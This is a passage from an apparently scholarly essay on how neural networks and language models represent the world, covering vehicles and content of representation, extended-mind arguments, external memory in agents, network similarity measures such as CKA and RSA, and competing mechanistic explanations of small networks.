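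Second, the model's success must depend on how well these relations match the world. Williams defines success by the model's training. Text prediction rewards the likely continuation, whether or not it is true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, a model that still completed "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would correctly predict what people write, even though the answer was false. Fine-tuning on human ratings, however, can reward an answer because it is true. Williams allows that a model trained only on prediction might represent facts about the world as a step towards predicting text, but its training alone doesn't show that it does.

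Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also appeal to training. They set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world: it must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying this information helped the system. A language model gets its information from what people have written, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities by reading. On this account, a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body to represent the world. Having one isn't enough either, since the model could receive pixels and still represent only patterns of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning for accuracy meets the second condition, and more tentatively that text prediction can meet it in restricted domains such as board games.

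Both accounts may rely too heavily on human ratings. A rating depends on what the rater believes, so raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would favour "Warsaw" just as text prediction does. Training selects for truth more reliably when someone checks the answers, or when the reward comes from running a program the model wrote. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post adds that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. If such tuning is enough for content, representation is much more common than the debate about language models suggests.

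Williams proposes an experiment that could distinguish the two kinds of content. Researchers would change a model's activations to match either the world or the statistics of text more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. This requires cases where the world and the text statistics differ. For instance, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital.

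In 2023, Chen and colleagues came closest to showing that models represent geography itself. They shifted two models' activity for city names towards or away from the cities' true coordinates. Shifting it away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, and shifting it towards them helped slightly. But they did not test whether the activity corresponds to patterns in text instead, and they scored the models on true answers, although both had only learned to predict text. The experiment is therefore evidence that the models use something like a map, but it does not show that the map's content is geographical.

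Othello-GPT can't settle the question either, because a complete list of moves determines the board, whereas Poland's capital could change while the texts stayed the same. The model's internal state can be wrong about the board, but every such error is also an error about what follows from the moves.

### How outside samples help to find internal vehicles

In Shea's cluster proposal, the environment also helps to identify the vehicles. Suppose the activity of a hidden unit runs from 0 to 1. If the training samples produce values of 0.1, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.9, the activities form two clusters. If other samples had also produced 0.5 and 0.55, there would be three. The distances between activity levels are the same in both cases, so the boundaries between clusters, and therefore between vehicles, depend on the samples.

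It may seem odd to count part of the environment as a vehicle, since vehicles are supposed to be parts of a mechanism. Shea attributes this impression to the example of the digital computer, whose designers choose its vehicles in advance, whereas nobody has chosen a brain's. Biologists know in detail how a neuron fires and can describe what happens in a brain at many levels, from molecules upwards, but this doesn't tell them which description matters for representation. Shea concludes that theorists have to identify vehicles and contents together.

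He distinguishes three ways in which vehicles might depend on the environment, and accepts only the weakest without reservation.

| What the environment would decide | Example | Shea's view |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal states count as the same vehicle | Training samples fix the borders between clusters | Accepts it |
| Which parts of the system could be vehicles at all | Evolutionary purpose fixes what counts as one working part | Thinks it less plausible but doesn't rule it out |
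| Which parts of the surroundings belong to a vehicle | One vehicle lies partly in a robot's circuits and partly in the room | Rejects it |

Shea's argument starts from what theorists gain by positing representations. A behaviourist can describe what an animal does without mentioning anything inside it. Positing internal vehicles improves on this because they can cause behaviour, and because the same vehicle can have similar effects whenever it occurs. Shea infers that occurrences of the same vehicle should have something physical in common inside the system. Clusters meet this requirement, because once a researcher has used the samples to find that activity below 0.2 forms one vehicle, they can describe that vehicle without mentioning the samples again.

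On Shea's theory, two networks that finish training with exactly the same weights could contain different vehicles if they were trained on different samples. This is hard to accept, because the networks will respond identically to every future input and no experiment on them could reveal the difference. It could matter only to an explanation of how each network came to succeed, which is what Shea wants vehicles to explain. A researcher who wants to predict what the networks will do next has no reason to distinguish them.

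Shea rejects vehicles that are partly inside the head and partly outside it, because processing has to act on a vehicle as a unit and he sees no clear model of how it could do so in that case. He has no objection to written symbols as vehicles. When someone works out an argument on paper, some of the steps take place outside the head, but each written word is entirely outside it.

### Hurley's question and Otto's notebook

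Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, asks whether vehicles could extend into the environment. She first distinguishes upbringing and evolution, which explain why a person can have a certain type of thought, from vehicles, which explain a particular thought on a particular occasion. Similarly, training samples explain why a network has a cluster for vowels, but they are no longer present when it classifies a new word, so they are not vehicles of what it represents then.

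Hurley's case for external vehicles starts from distributed processing in the brain. A relation between events in different parts of the brain can be a vehicle even if no single cell monitors it. She asks why relations between the brain and the things it continuously interacts with should not also qualify.

Hurley argues that people's ability to think about absent things doesn't rule out vehicles in the environment, because the same content can have different vehicles on different occasions. Someone who reasons about a triangle on paper may be using the pen and paper as part of the vehicle, while someone who imagines the triangle is not. Hurley leaves open whether vehicles ever extend into the environment.

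For artificial networks, one reply to Hurley doesn't depend on what happens in brains. Anything outside a network can affect its output only through its inputs, so whenever the network responds to something outside, some of its activations already carry the relevant information and can serve as vehicles. This makes an external vehicle unnecessary at the moment of use, though external vehicles such as notes could still hold information between uses.

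A notebook is the central example in *The Extended Mind*, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in the same year as Hurley's paper. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They rely on the facts that he always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what it contains.

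Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a causal connection to a system doesn't make something part of that system. A thermostat responds to the air in a room, but the air is not part of the thermostat. They also argued that mental states have their contents in their own right, while the marks in a notebook mean something only because of the conventions of a language.

Clark replied that what matters is whether the larger system, including the notebook, does what a system with an ordinary memory does. Connecting the notebook to Otto doesn't have to make the notebook itself think, just as connecting a neuron to others doesn't make it think. This is a fair answer to the first objection, but it leaves a disagreement about how similar the two systems have to be. For example, Inga's memories change one another without any effort from her, while the entries in Otto's notebook stay the same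 until he rewrites them.

We can ask whether a note is a vehicle without deciding whether it is part of the system. A road sign represents the way to town, and drivers use it, but nobody thinks it is part of the driver. The tests for internal states also apply to notes. Behaviour should depend on the note, and it should be possible for the note to be wrong in a way that explains the resulting mistakes. Otto's notebook passes both tests, because if someone changed "53rd" to "63rd", Otto would walk to 63rd Street. The museum fails the second test because it can't misrepresent its own address, just as a red object can't misrepresent its own colour.

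### Agents that leave marks for themselves

A very simple machine can pass both tests. One example is a robot with no internal memory that carries parcels from the left end of a corridor to the right end. The middle of the corridor looks the same in both directions, and the robot can't sense whether it is carrying anything. But it can always see a switch, which it turns on when it loads a parcel and off when it unloads one. In the middle, it goes right if the switch is on and left if it is off. If someone turns the switch off while the robot is carrying a parcel, the robot carries the parcel back to the left. It makes this mistake because the switch misrepresents whether it is loaded.

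For this robot, the value of Marstaller and colleagues' measure, R, depends on whether the switch counts as something the robot senses or as one of its internal states, even though the mechanism and the behaviour are the same either way. If the robot senses the switch, the sensor readings remove all uncertainty about whether it is loaded, so R is 0. If the switch is an internal state, R is 1 bit in the middle of the corridor, provided loaded and unloaded trips are equally common.

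Researchers who train agents with external memory have drawn the boundary between agent and environment in different places. *Learning Policies with External Memory* counts the memory as part of the agent, which consists of a set of memory bits and a learner whose actions can change them. With enough bits, the whole agent can behave optimally in an environment it can only partly observe, even though the learner has no memory of its own. *The act of remembering* (2020) instead makes the memory part of a "memory-augmented environment". The agent's actions include writing to the memory, and its observations include the memory's contents. Whether the memory is counted as part of the agent or the environment doesn't affect whether the bits represent anything.

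Someone gave these agents their memory bits. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) instead studies ordinary features of the surroundings. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier. If Alice folds the corner of a page whenever she stops reading, and nobody else touches the book, then seeing the folded page guarantees that she has seen it unfolded before. The paper proves that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

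In their experiments, agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal and chose each move from the current view alone. In some versions, a line on the ground showed the shortest route. A simple agent that could see the line earned more reward with 16 learnable weights per action than one without the line did with 64. Without a line, such agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. The researchers define an agent as externalising memory if it would need more capacity to do equally well without the artifact, which here is the line.

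This definition covers more than memory in the everyday sense. For example, a line showing the shortest route is more like a signpost than a memory, since the agent had no part in drawing it. Geometric landmarks also reduced the required capacity in some comparisons, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from making places easier to tell apart.

The best candidate for a memory is the gradually fading trail that the agent left as it moved. An agent with 256 weights per action and a visible trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one. With 400 weights, the result was similar but not statistically significant. The agents were not rewarded for leaving a useful trail. They left one just by moving, and learned to benefit from it.

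These results show that agents learn better when there is a trail. They are weaker evidence about whether agents use the trail than an ablation would be, because Martin and colleagues compared agents trained with a trail to agents trained without one, and did not remove the trail from an agent that had learned to rely on it.

The evidence for misrepresentation is weaker still. An artifact in their strict sense can't misrepresent, because it guarantees what it indicates, as information does in Dretske's theory. They admit that some external memories will be less certain. One of their lines seems to misrepresent, because it led towards the goal and then veered off, but the agents trained with it from the start, so they could learn how far to rely on it. In two comparisons, simple agents with this misleading line did at least as well as larger agents with no line.

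A better test would resemble patching. Researchers could train an agent with a reliable trail, redraw the trail without further training, and predict from the new trail where the agent will go wrong. This should be easier than patching an activation vector, because the experimenter can see the trail without a probe.

### Notes that a language model writes for itself

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is in some ways like the corridor robot. Each word it writes becomes part of its input for the next. The model also keeps some activations from earlier positions, but the same weights could recompute them from the text, so in principle the text is enough to restore everything the model has worked out. If a program saves a note to a file, clears the conversation and loads the note the next day, the note may be the only remaining record of what the model found.

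Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested written reasoning in 2023 by inserting mistakes into it before the model gave its answer. The answer often changed on some tasks, where the reasoning was therefore something like Otto's notebook, and rarely changed on others, where it was more like a commentary. These results may not hold for newer models, but researchers can still use the method to intervene on the text directly. They can also use it to test for misrepresentation, by checking whether a wrong answer is the one that would follow from the inserted mistake.

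Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in a system that combines a language model with external memory and other tools belongs to the model, the temporary state of the whole system, or one of its modules. It seems best to count a saved note as the vehicle between sessions, and both the note and the activations it produces as vehicles while the model reads it. If the note contains a mistake, one can trace the model's later errors back to it.

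The note's content for the model may still differ from its English meaning. A model might answer better after writing a long note only because the extra words give it more steps of computation. In that case, replacing the words with meaningless filler of the same length would not change its performance. Lanham and colleagues also tried this, and found that filler did not help their model the way written reasoning did. If a future model did equally well with filler, the English meaning of its notes would not explain what it does, even though a person could still read them.

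## Why can networks that behave alike differ inside?

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input even though their activations and weights differ. The red detector shows how easily this happens. Its hidden layer is (r + o, r − o), where r is 1 for red objects and o is 1 for round ones. Let Q be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2. Multiplying the hidden layer by Q gives

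Q(r + o, r − o) = (√2 r, √2 o)

The weights into the hidden layer are now QW instead of W. To compensate, we multiply the output weights by the inverse of Q, which here is Q itself. This changes the output weights from (½, ½) to (0.71, 0), and the output is still r.

| Object | Original hidden layer | New hidden layer | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cube | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Red cube | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | 1 |
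| White ball | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) | 0 |
| Red ball | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | 1 |

One unit now carries only "red", and the other carries only "round" and has no effect on the output. No test of behaviour could tell the two networks apart, even though each unit in the original mixes colour and shape. A probe that reads colour by adding the two units works in the original network but fails in the new one, where the sum is 1.41 for both the red cube and the white ball.

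In a purely linear network, any invertible matrix Q will do, because the output weights W₂ become W₂Q⁻¹ and

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW) = W₂W

Some of these matrices stretch the hidden layer as well as rotating it, so networks that behave alike can differ even in the distances between their activation vectors. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every set of weights that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. For a task about a hierarchy of items, they had enough freedom to choose weights that arranged the items' activation vectors in the shape of an elephant.

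### Which changes survive in nonlinear networks?

Most of these changes no longer preserve the network's behaviour once the units are nonlinear. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, the original red detector gives the wrong output for the white ball. The new version has no negative activations, so it still outputs 0.

Reordering a layer's units never changes the network's output, provided their output weights move with them. With ReLU, multiplying all the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), combinations of these two changes are the only invertible matrices that give the same result whether applied before or after a ReLU. Braun and colleagues altered networks in other ways without changing their answers. They inserted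 units with output weights of zero, split units into two copies with half the output weight each, and added input weights that respond only to patterns absent from the data.

Single units in a ReLU network are better candidates for representations than the linear example suggests, because rotating a ReLU layer generally changes the network's output, even if the next layer reverses the rotation. But the units' order, their level of activity and to some extent their number are still arbitrary. For example, if twice as many units respond to colour as to shape, half of the colour units may be copies.

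Networks that behave alike can differ in the angles between their activation directions, since rescaling one unit changes those angles. In a transformer, one can also rotate the whole residual stream without changing the network's behaviour, provided one adjusts the matrices through which layers read from and write to the stream, and accounts for the normalisation steps between layers. This is possible because no ReLU acts on the stream's individual units. There is therefore less reason to treat a single coordinate of the residual stream as a vehicle than to treat a unit inside a feed-forward block as one.

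All of these operations change the weights, so comparing two networks' weights one by one reveals little. However, a group of weights can keep the same function. The colour part of the red detector's weights writes (1, 1) in the original network and (1.41, 0) in the new one, but in both it reads redness and adds r to the output. Anyone comparing parameter decompositions across networks should therefore compare what the parts do.

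### Why trained networks are not arbitrary

Training may favour some networks over others that behave the same. Suppose small random errors affect the weights. In the new red detector, the output weight from the "round" unit is zero. If an error raises it to 0.1, the output for every ball rises by 0.14. The same error would not change the output of a detector whose second unit always outputs zero.

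Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, the average error grows with

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where H contains the hidden activations for all the training inputs and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The networks that minimise this sum carry only what the task requires. Their hidden layers can differ by a rotation or reflection but not in the distances between inputs. Noise in the inputs doesn't impose this restriction, and neither does the need to do well on new data.

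Experiments with ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits gave similar results. Adding idle or rescaled units did not change accuracy on new images, but it made accuracy fall faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. They also rearranged one network's activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. Nonlinear networks can therefore also behave alike but differ inside, although the researchers had to search deliberately for the elephant arrangement.

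### Comparing activations without matching units

Researchers who want to compare two networks need a measure that ignores at least the order of the units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does what Laakso and Cottrell did with their colour networks, and correlates the distances d between the activation vectors for each pair of inputs i and j:

RSA = corr(dᵢⱼ in network A, dᵢⱼ in network B)

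According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the original version in neuroscience used a rank correlation, so only the order of the distances mattered.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the activations themselves. Let X and Y contain the two networks' activation vectors, with one row per input, after subtracting each unit's average. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

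The numerator of CKA is large when units in one network vary together with units in the other. An equivalent method takes the dot product of every pair of activation vectors within each network, giving two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially a measure of the angle between these tables.

Both measures are unaffected by rotation, reordering and uniform scaling, so both give 1 for the two red detectors above. Rank-based RSA is also unaffected by any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order. Stretching along one direction can change both measures, even when the stretch has no effect on behaviour. Neither measure uses the next layer's weights.

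The two measures can disagree about which of two networks is closer to a third. Suppose each network has one hidden unit, with these activations:

| Network | Sparrow | Robin | Penguin | Lorry | CKA with A | Rank-based RSA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.90 | 1 |

Compared with A, B scrambles the arrangement of the birds but keeps the lorry far away, while C preserves the order of all the distances but moves the lorry much closer. B is more similar to A than C is by CKA, because the lorry accounts for most of the variation, but C is more similar by rank-based RSA. The two measures disagree because this version of RSA uses ranks. With an ordinary correlation, RSA gives 0.99 for B and 0.90 for C, which agrees with CKA.

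In real data, the choice of similarity measure often matters less. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that CKA gave higher scores than RSA to one visual region of the brain and lower scores to early visual areas, but the two measures' scores had a correlation of 0.91 across regions.

### Easy properties take up most of the variance

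Stretching can make these scores badly misleading. Suppose a red detector has the hidden layer (r, 3o) and its output reads only the first unit. Its CKA is 0.11 with a network whose hidden layer contains only r, and 0.99 with one whose hidden layer contains only o. CKA makes the red detector appear almost identical to a roundness detector because roundness accounts for 90% of the variance in its hidden layer.

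The same problem occurs in trained networks that no one has stretched. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two unrelated properties of lists of 32 binary inputs, with a separate output for each property. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned to compute both perfectly, including for new lists.

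The researchers then used each property to predict the activity of the last hidden layer and measured the share of the variance it explained. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy property explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%. The hard property's small share doesn't mean that the network barely uses it. Moving the activity along the direction for either property reversed the network's answers about that property and left its answers about the other unchanged, except when the researchers moved it extremely far along the hard direction. Reversing the answers about the hard property took a smaller movement than reversing those about the easy one.

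Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy properties first. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Hard properties can also be represented in several ways. For example, "exactly one of A and B" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which involve different intermediate steps. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard property first and also counted the variance explained by every combination of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

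Properties also took up less variance if they were rare in the training data or came later in a transformer's output. The pattern has exceptions, such as ResNet image classifiers, in which shape took up more variance than colour for pictures of single objects, although colour was easier to learn.

This affects any method that treats variance as a sign of importance. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which a network's activity varied most, its output was still perfect for the easy property but no better than chance for the hard one. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, since their training favours reconstructing high-variance activity. In RSA, networks that computed two hard properties appeared less similar to one another than to networks that computed only easy ones. A different distance measure, based on angles, gave similar results.

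Giving every direction equal weight isn't a good solution, because most directions in such a layer have nothing to do with the output. Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every step depends on the numbers, but no simple probe could read them. Trained networks are unlikely to work like this because the method is usually too slow to be practical, but the example shows that a computation doesn't need readable intermediate states.

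### Do different models converge?

Despite this freedom, trained networks often look surprisingly similar. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some are trained on images and others on text. They fed pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that more capable models had higher similarity scores.

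In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of this rise comes from model size. CKA between unrelated activations increases with the number of units. With 1,024 inputs and two layers of 4,096 units each, independent random activity gives a CKA of roughly 4,096 / (4,096 + 1,024), or 0.8. Deeper models also provide more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the pair with the highest score.

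To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the best score many times. If t is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if this is negative. A raw score of 0.6 with a t of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues retested 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure of shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. This measure finds the ten inputs closest to each input in each model and calculates the fraction that the two models share. With 1,024 inputs, chance alone would give about 1%, however many units the models have. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but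 not on the overall geometry. However, the remaining correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence for global convergence, though weaker than before calibration.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This score also rose with capability, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

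They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. At a tolerance where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's contribution to 39%, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Any such requirement must lower the scores, but under this one they also rose less with capability. This supports the view that models are more alike in which inputs they relate than in how far apart they place them.

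The evidence that the agreement is global is weaker. The shortest network of links always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links make up at least half of the total. So the new score is also partly local, which may help explain the very high correlation.

Models that converge may also have less in common than they seem to. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may converge mainly on the easiest properties, which dominate every model's activity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* cites a proof that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and properties grows with a model's size. It also argues that similar internal structure doesn't by itself show that two models represent the same reality.

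*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a reason to expect even single units to converge. Its theorems concern networks that solve a hard task with no more units than they need. If linear maps relate the activity of two such networks in each of two adjacent layers, the units in the earlier layer must match one to one, apart from their order and scale. This is because a ReLU unit's response has a kink where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't remove the kink, so if the units were misaligned, the next layers would no longer match.

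Yamins and Nayebi's theorems are compatible with the results of Braun and colleagues because the theorems exclude idle and duplicate units. Large models usually have many more units than they need, so it is unclear how much the theorems imply about them. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, in which many units must still match approximately when there is a small mismatch between the layers.

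### Several explanations of one network

Researchers may find several incompatible explanations of how even a single network works, despite having all its weights and activations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network that computes whether exactly one of A and B is true. With two hidden layers of three units, it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

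They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer for every test input on its own. On average, they found about 536 ways to describe a circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or". The first unit of the red detector, r + o, shows how one unit can be two gates. It takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it computes "red or round" if any value above ½ counts as "on", and "red and round" if only values above 1½ count.

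Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for groups of units whose activity matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match had to hold under interventions like those in patching experiments. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

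Some of these explanations probably pass only because the tests are weak. A circuit that works on its own may not be what the full network relies on, and finding 85 such circuits may partly reflect redundancy. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify every part it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow the options to one. The matches that survived interventions are harder to dismiss, since many researchers would accept such a result as confirmation.

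Networks that behave alike can also differ in how their units depend on one another. Bleher mapped which groups of units in the quadrant-sorting networks affect other units when suppressed together. The maps of the hand-built networks had at most 23 elements, while those of the trained networks had up to 365. But networks with random weights produced maps similar in size to those of the trained networks, so a complicated pattern of dependencies is not evidence that a network has learned it.

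In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They may be right, but Méloux and colleagues' results show that the usual tests are not enough to identify such an explanation.

### Which measure for which question?

Each measure is reasonable for some questions and misleading for others.

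| Question | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do two networks behave alike? | Comparing outputs, including for unusual inputs | Their internal workings may differ |
| Can a linear map recover one layer's activity from the other's? | Linear regression between the layers | The result depends on which layer predicts which |
| Do two layers arrange inputs at similar relative distances? | CKA or RSA, calibrated by shuffling | High-variance properties dominate |
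| Do two layers have the same inputs as neighbours? | Neighbour overlap | It ignores distances |
| Do single units correspond? | Matching units after reordering and rescaling | Copies and idle units |
| Does the network use a property? | Ablation and patching | More than one explanation may pass |

Regression scores depend on which layer is used to predict the other, because a layer that carries extra properties can predict one that lacks them, but the reverse may fail. The hidden layer (r, 3o) perfectly predicts a layer that contains only r, while r alone carries no information about o. Braun and colleagues found that regression scores depended more on this kind of difference than on whether two networks computed the same function.

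Intervening on a representation is the best test of whether a network uses it, but researchers tend to choose what to intervene on using probes, clusters or principal components. They can therefore confirm that a prominent property matters and still miss a less prominent one that matters just as much. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking which parts of it the known representations can't explain. In their two-property networks, this would quickly reveal the overlooked property, because changing the activity that represents the easy property has no effect on half of the outputs.

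## Is there one right choice of vehicle?

At most one of the 85 circuits that each reproduced a small network's answers can be the one correct account of how it works. Perhaps one of them is, and nobody has found a test to identify it. Vehicle realists similarly think that the vehicles of representation exist whether or not anyone can identify them. Others think the choice of vehicle depends partly on the researcher's methods or purpose. Most of this debate concerns brains, where researchers can't record every cell or rerun the same moment. They can do both with an artificial network, which weakens some of the arguments but not others.

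### Realism about vehicles

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan is a realist about vehicles but takes a looser view of content. A "realization function" groups a system's physical states by the causal roles they play in some ability, such as seeing where things are. An "interpretation function" then assigns contents to these groups. Egan compares the groups to genes, which are real even though molecular biologists group chemical structures by their power to produce proteins and ignore many of the chemical details. Patterns of activity in hidden units can likewise be vehicles if they help cause the behaviour that the theory explains.

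Egan holds that content depends partly on what one wants to explain. The state that makes a frog strike might represent "fly" in an account of how the frog lives in its environment, and the same state might represent "small dark moving thing" in an account of how its visual system works. Egan therefore treats content as a gloss that connects the theory with the ability it explains, rather than as part of the theory.

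This makes Egan's realism weaker than it sounds. A state counts as a representation only if an interpretation assigns it content, and otherwise it is just a link in a causal chain. Its status as a representational vehicle depends on someone's interests, even though the state itself and its effects do not.

Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, is also a realist about content, and holds that causal facts fix it. Suppose a rat sets off from one place in a maze and finds food, and this success reinforces the processing that led it there. A brain cell active at the start correlates with being at that place, but also with a black dot on the floor there. On this view, the cell represents the location, because the location explains why the rat's route led to food, whereas the dot is relevant only as a sign of the location. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, also defends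 realism about content against Egan.

*Author's Reply to Frances Egan* argues that we should give up realism about vehicles too, because computational models of the brain are idealised. One model of vision, for example, assumes infinite precision and leaves out randomness. This objection is weak against an artificial network's own arithmetic, which the computer actually performs, apart from rounding. It is stronger against the directions and weight components that researchers extract, since these usually reproduce the network's behaviour only approximately.

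### When are two patterns the same vehicle?

Realists can argue that a vehicle is real because researchers keep finding it at different times, in different brains and with different instruments. Mace objects in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that this requires a way to tell when two patterns are the same, and that there is no agreed measure. Suppose a fluorescent protein makes active neurons glow, and researchers find a glowing group in each of two animals during the same behaviour. The vehicle might be the arrangement of the active cells, the connections between them or the places they send signals to. Requiring an exact match would not work, because connections differ between brains and change within each brain.

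Neuroscientists deal with this by coarse-graining, which means ignoring some of the variation. For instance, they average the activity of many cells or smooth out the timing of a cell's spikes. Mace thinks this is good scientific practice but poor support for realism, because it may treat different vehicles as the same or pick out a pattern that the brain doesn't use.

Mace's *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* separates two problems in the search for engrams, the lasting traces of memories. The first is where a vehicle's boundaries lie. If a researcher adds a few neurons to a group, it is unclear whether the larger group is a better estimate of the same vehicle or a different vehicle. The second is that molecules, synapses and groups of neurons are all candidates, and researchers can't easily decide between them by experiment because interventions in a brain change several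 things at once.

Artificial networks make it much easier to decide between rival candidates. In the red detector, if a researcher holds the hidden layer at (1, 1), the vector for a red cube, and changes the first column of W from (1, 1) to (5, 5), the output stays at 1. If the researcher instead leaves the weights alone and overwrites the hidden layer with (0, 0), the output falls to 0. The weights therefore affect the output only through the activations.

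This kind of experiment can't remove a direction while keeping the units it combines, because h₁ + h₂ can't change while h₁ and h₂ both stay fixed. The direction and the units are therefore not separate candidates in the way that a molecule and a synapse are.

The problem of sameness also remains. When we rotated the red detector's hidden layer, the step for red changed from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0). The two networks have the same vehicle for red if we identify vehicles by their effect on the output, but different vehicles if we identify them by the units involved. Further measurement couldn't settle which criterion to use, because we already know every number in both networks.

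One could instead convert activity from one network with a suitable matrix and transplant it into the other. This works perfectly for the two red detectors. But researchers then have to decide which conversions to allow, and sufficiently flexible ones can make even an untrained model appear to follow an algorithm. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge on them. Testing this also requires choosing a measure of similarity, and the evidence for convergence differs depending on whether the measure compares neighbours or exact distances.

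Mace considers whether a better instrument could settle the matter, and finds the idea circular, because checking that an instrument detects real vehicles requires already knowing what some of them are. Researchers who study artificial networks can partly avoid this problem by building networks whose workings they know and testing their methods on them. Such tests showed that sparse autoencoders miss most of the directions in artificial data. However, a method that works on a designed network may fail on a trained one.

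### Do researchers need content to find vehicles?

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan can't be a realist about vehicles while leaving content out of the theory. Experimenters look for neural activity that correlates with something such as a cue or a movement, and provisionally take the activity to represent it. They then revise their ideas about the vehicle and the content together. For example, they may start by treating a cell's firing rate as the vehicle and end up with the timing of its spikes or the activity of a whole population. Mace and Roskies think content is so central to this process that calling it a gloss is only a verbal manoeuvre. They expect Egan's view to collapse into either realism about both vehicles and content or pragmatism about both.

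Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the cue or movement is causally related to the activity but is not a content, and that the theory includes this causal relation. A vision scientist might begin by assuming that certain cells represent edges, find out exactly what they respond to, and then change the description. The original label helped the scientist find the vehicle, but that doesn't make the label essential to the vehicle.

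Othello-GPT provides evidence for both sides. To find the right direction, researchers had to guess that its content was "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. But changing the labels changed nothing in the model. The direction had the same effects before anyone looked for it, and Egan's realism requires only that.

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition also let researchers find candidate vehicles before labelling them. Mace and Roskies therefore describe a common way to find vehicles, but not the only one. The training data still influence which candidates appear, and researchers often judge a method by how easily they can describe its results.

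### Several contents in the same cells

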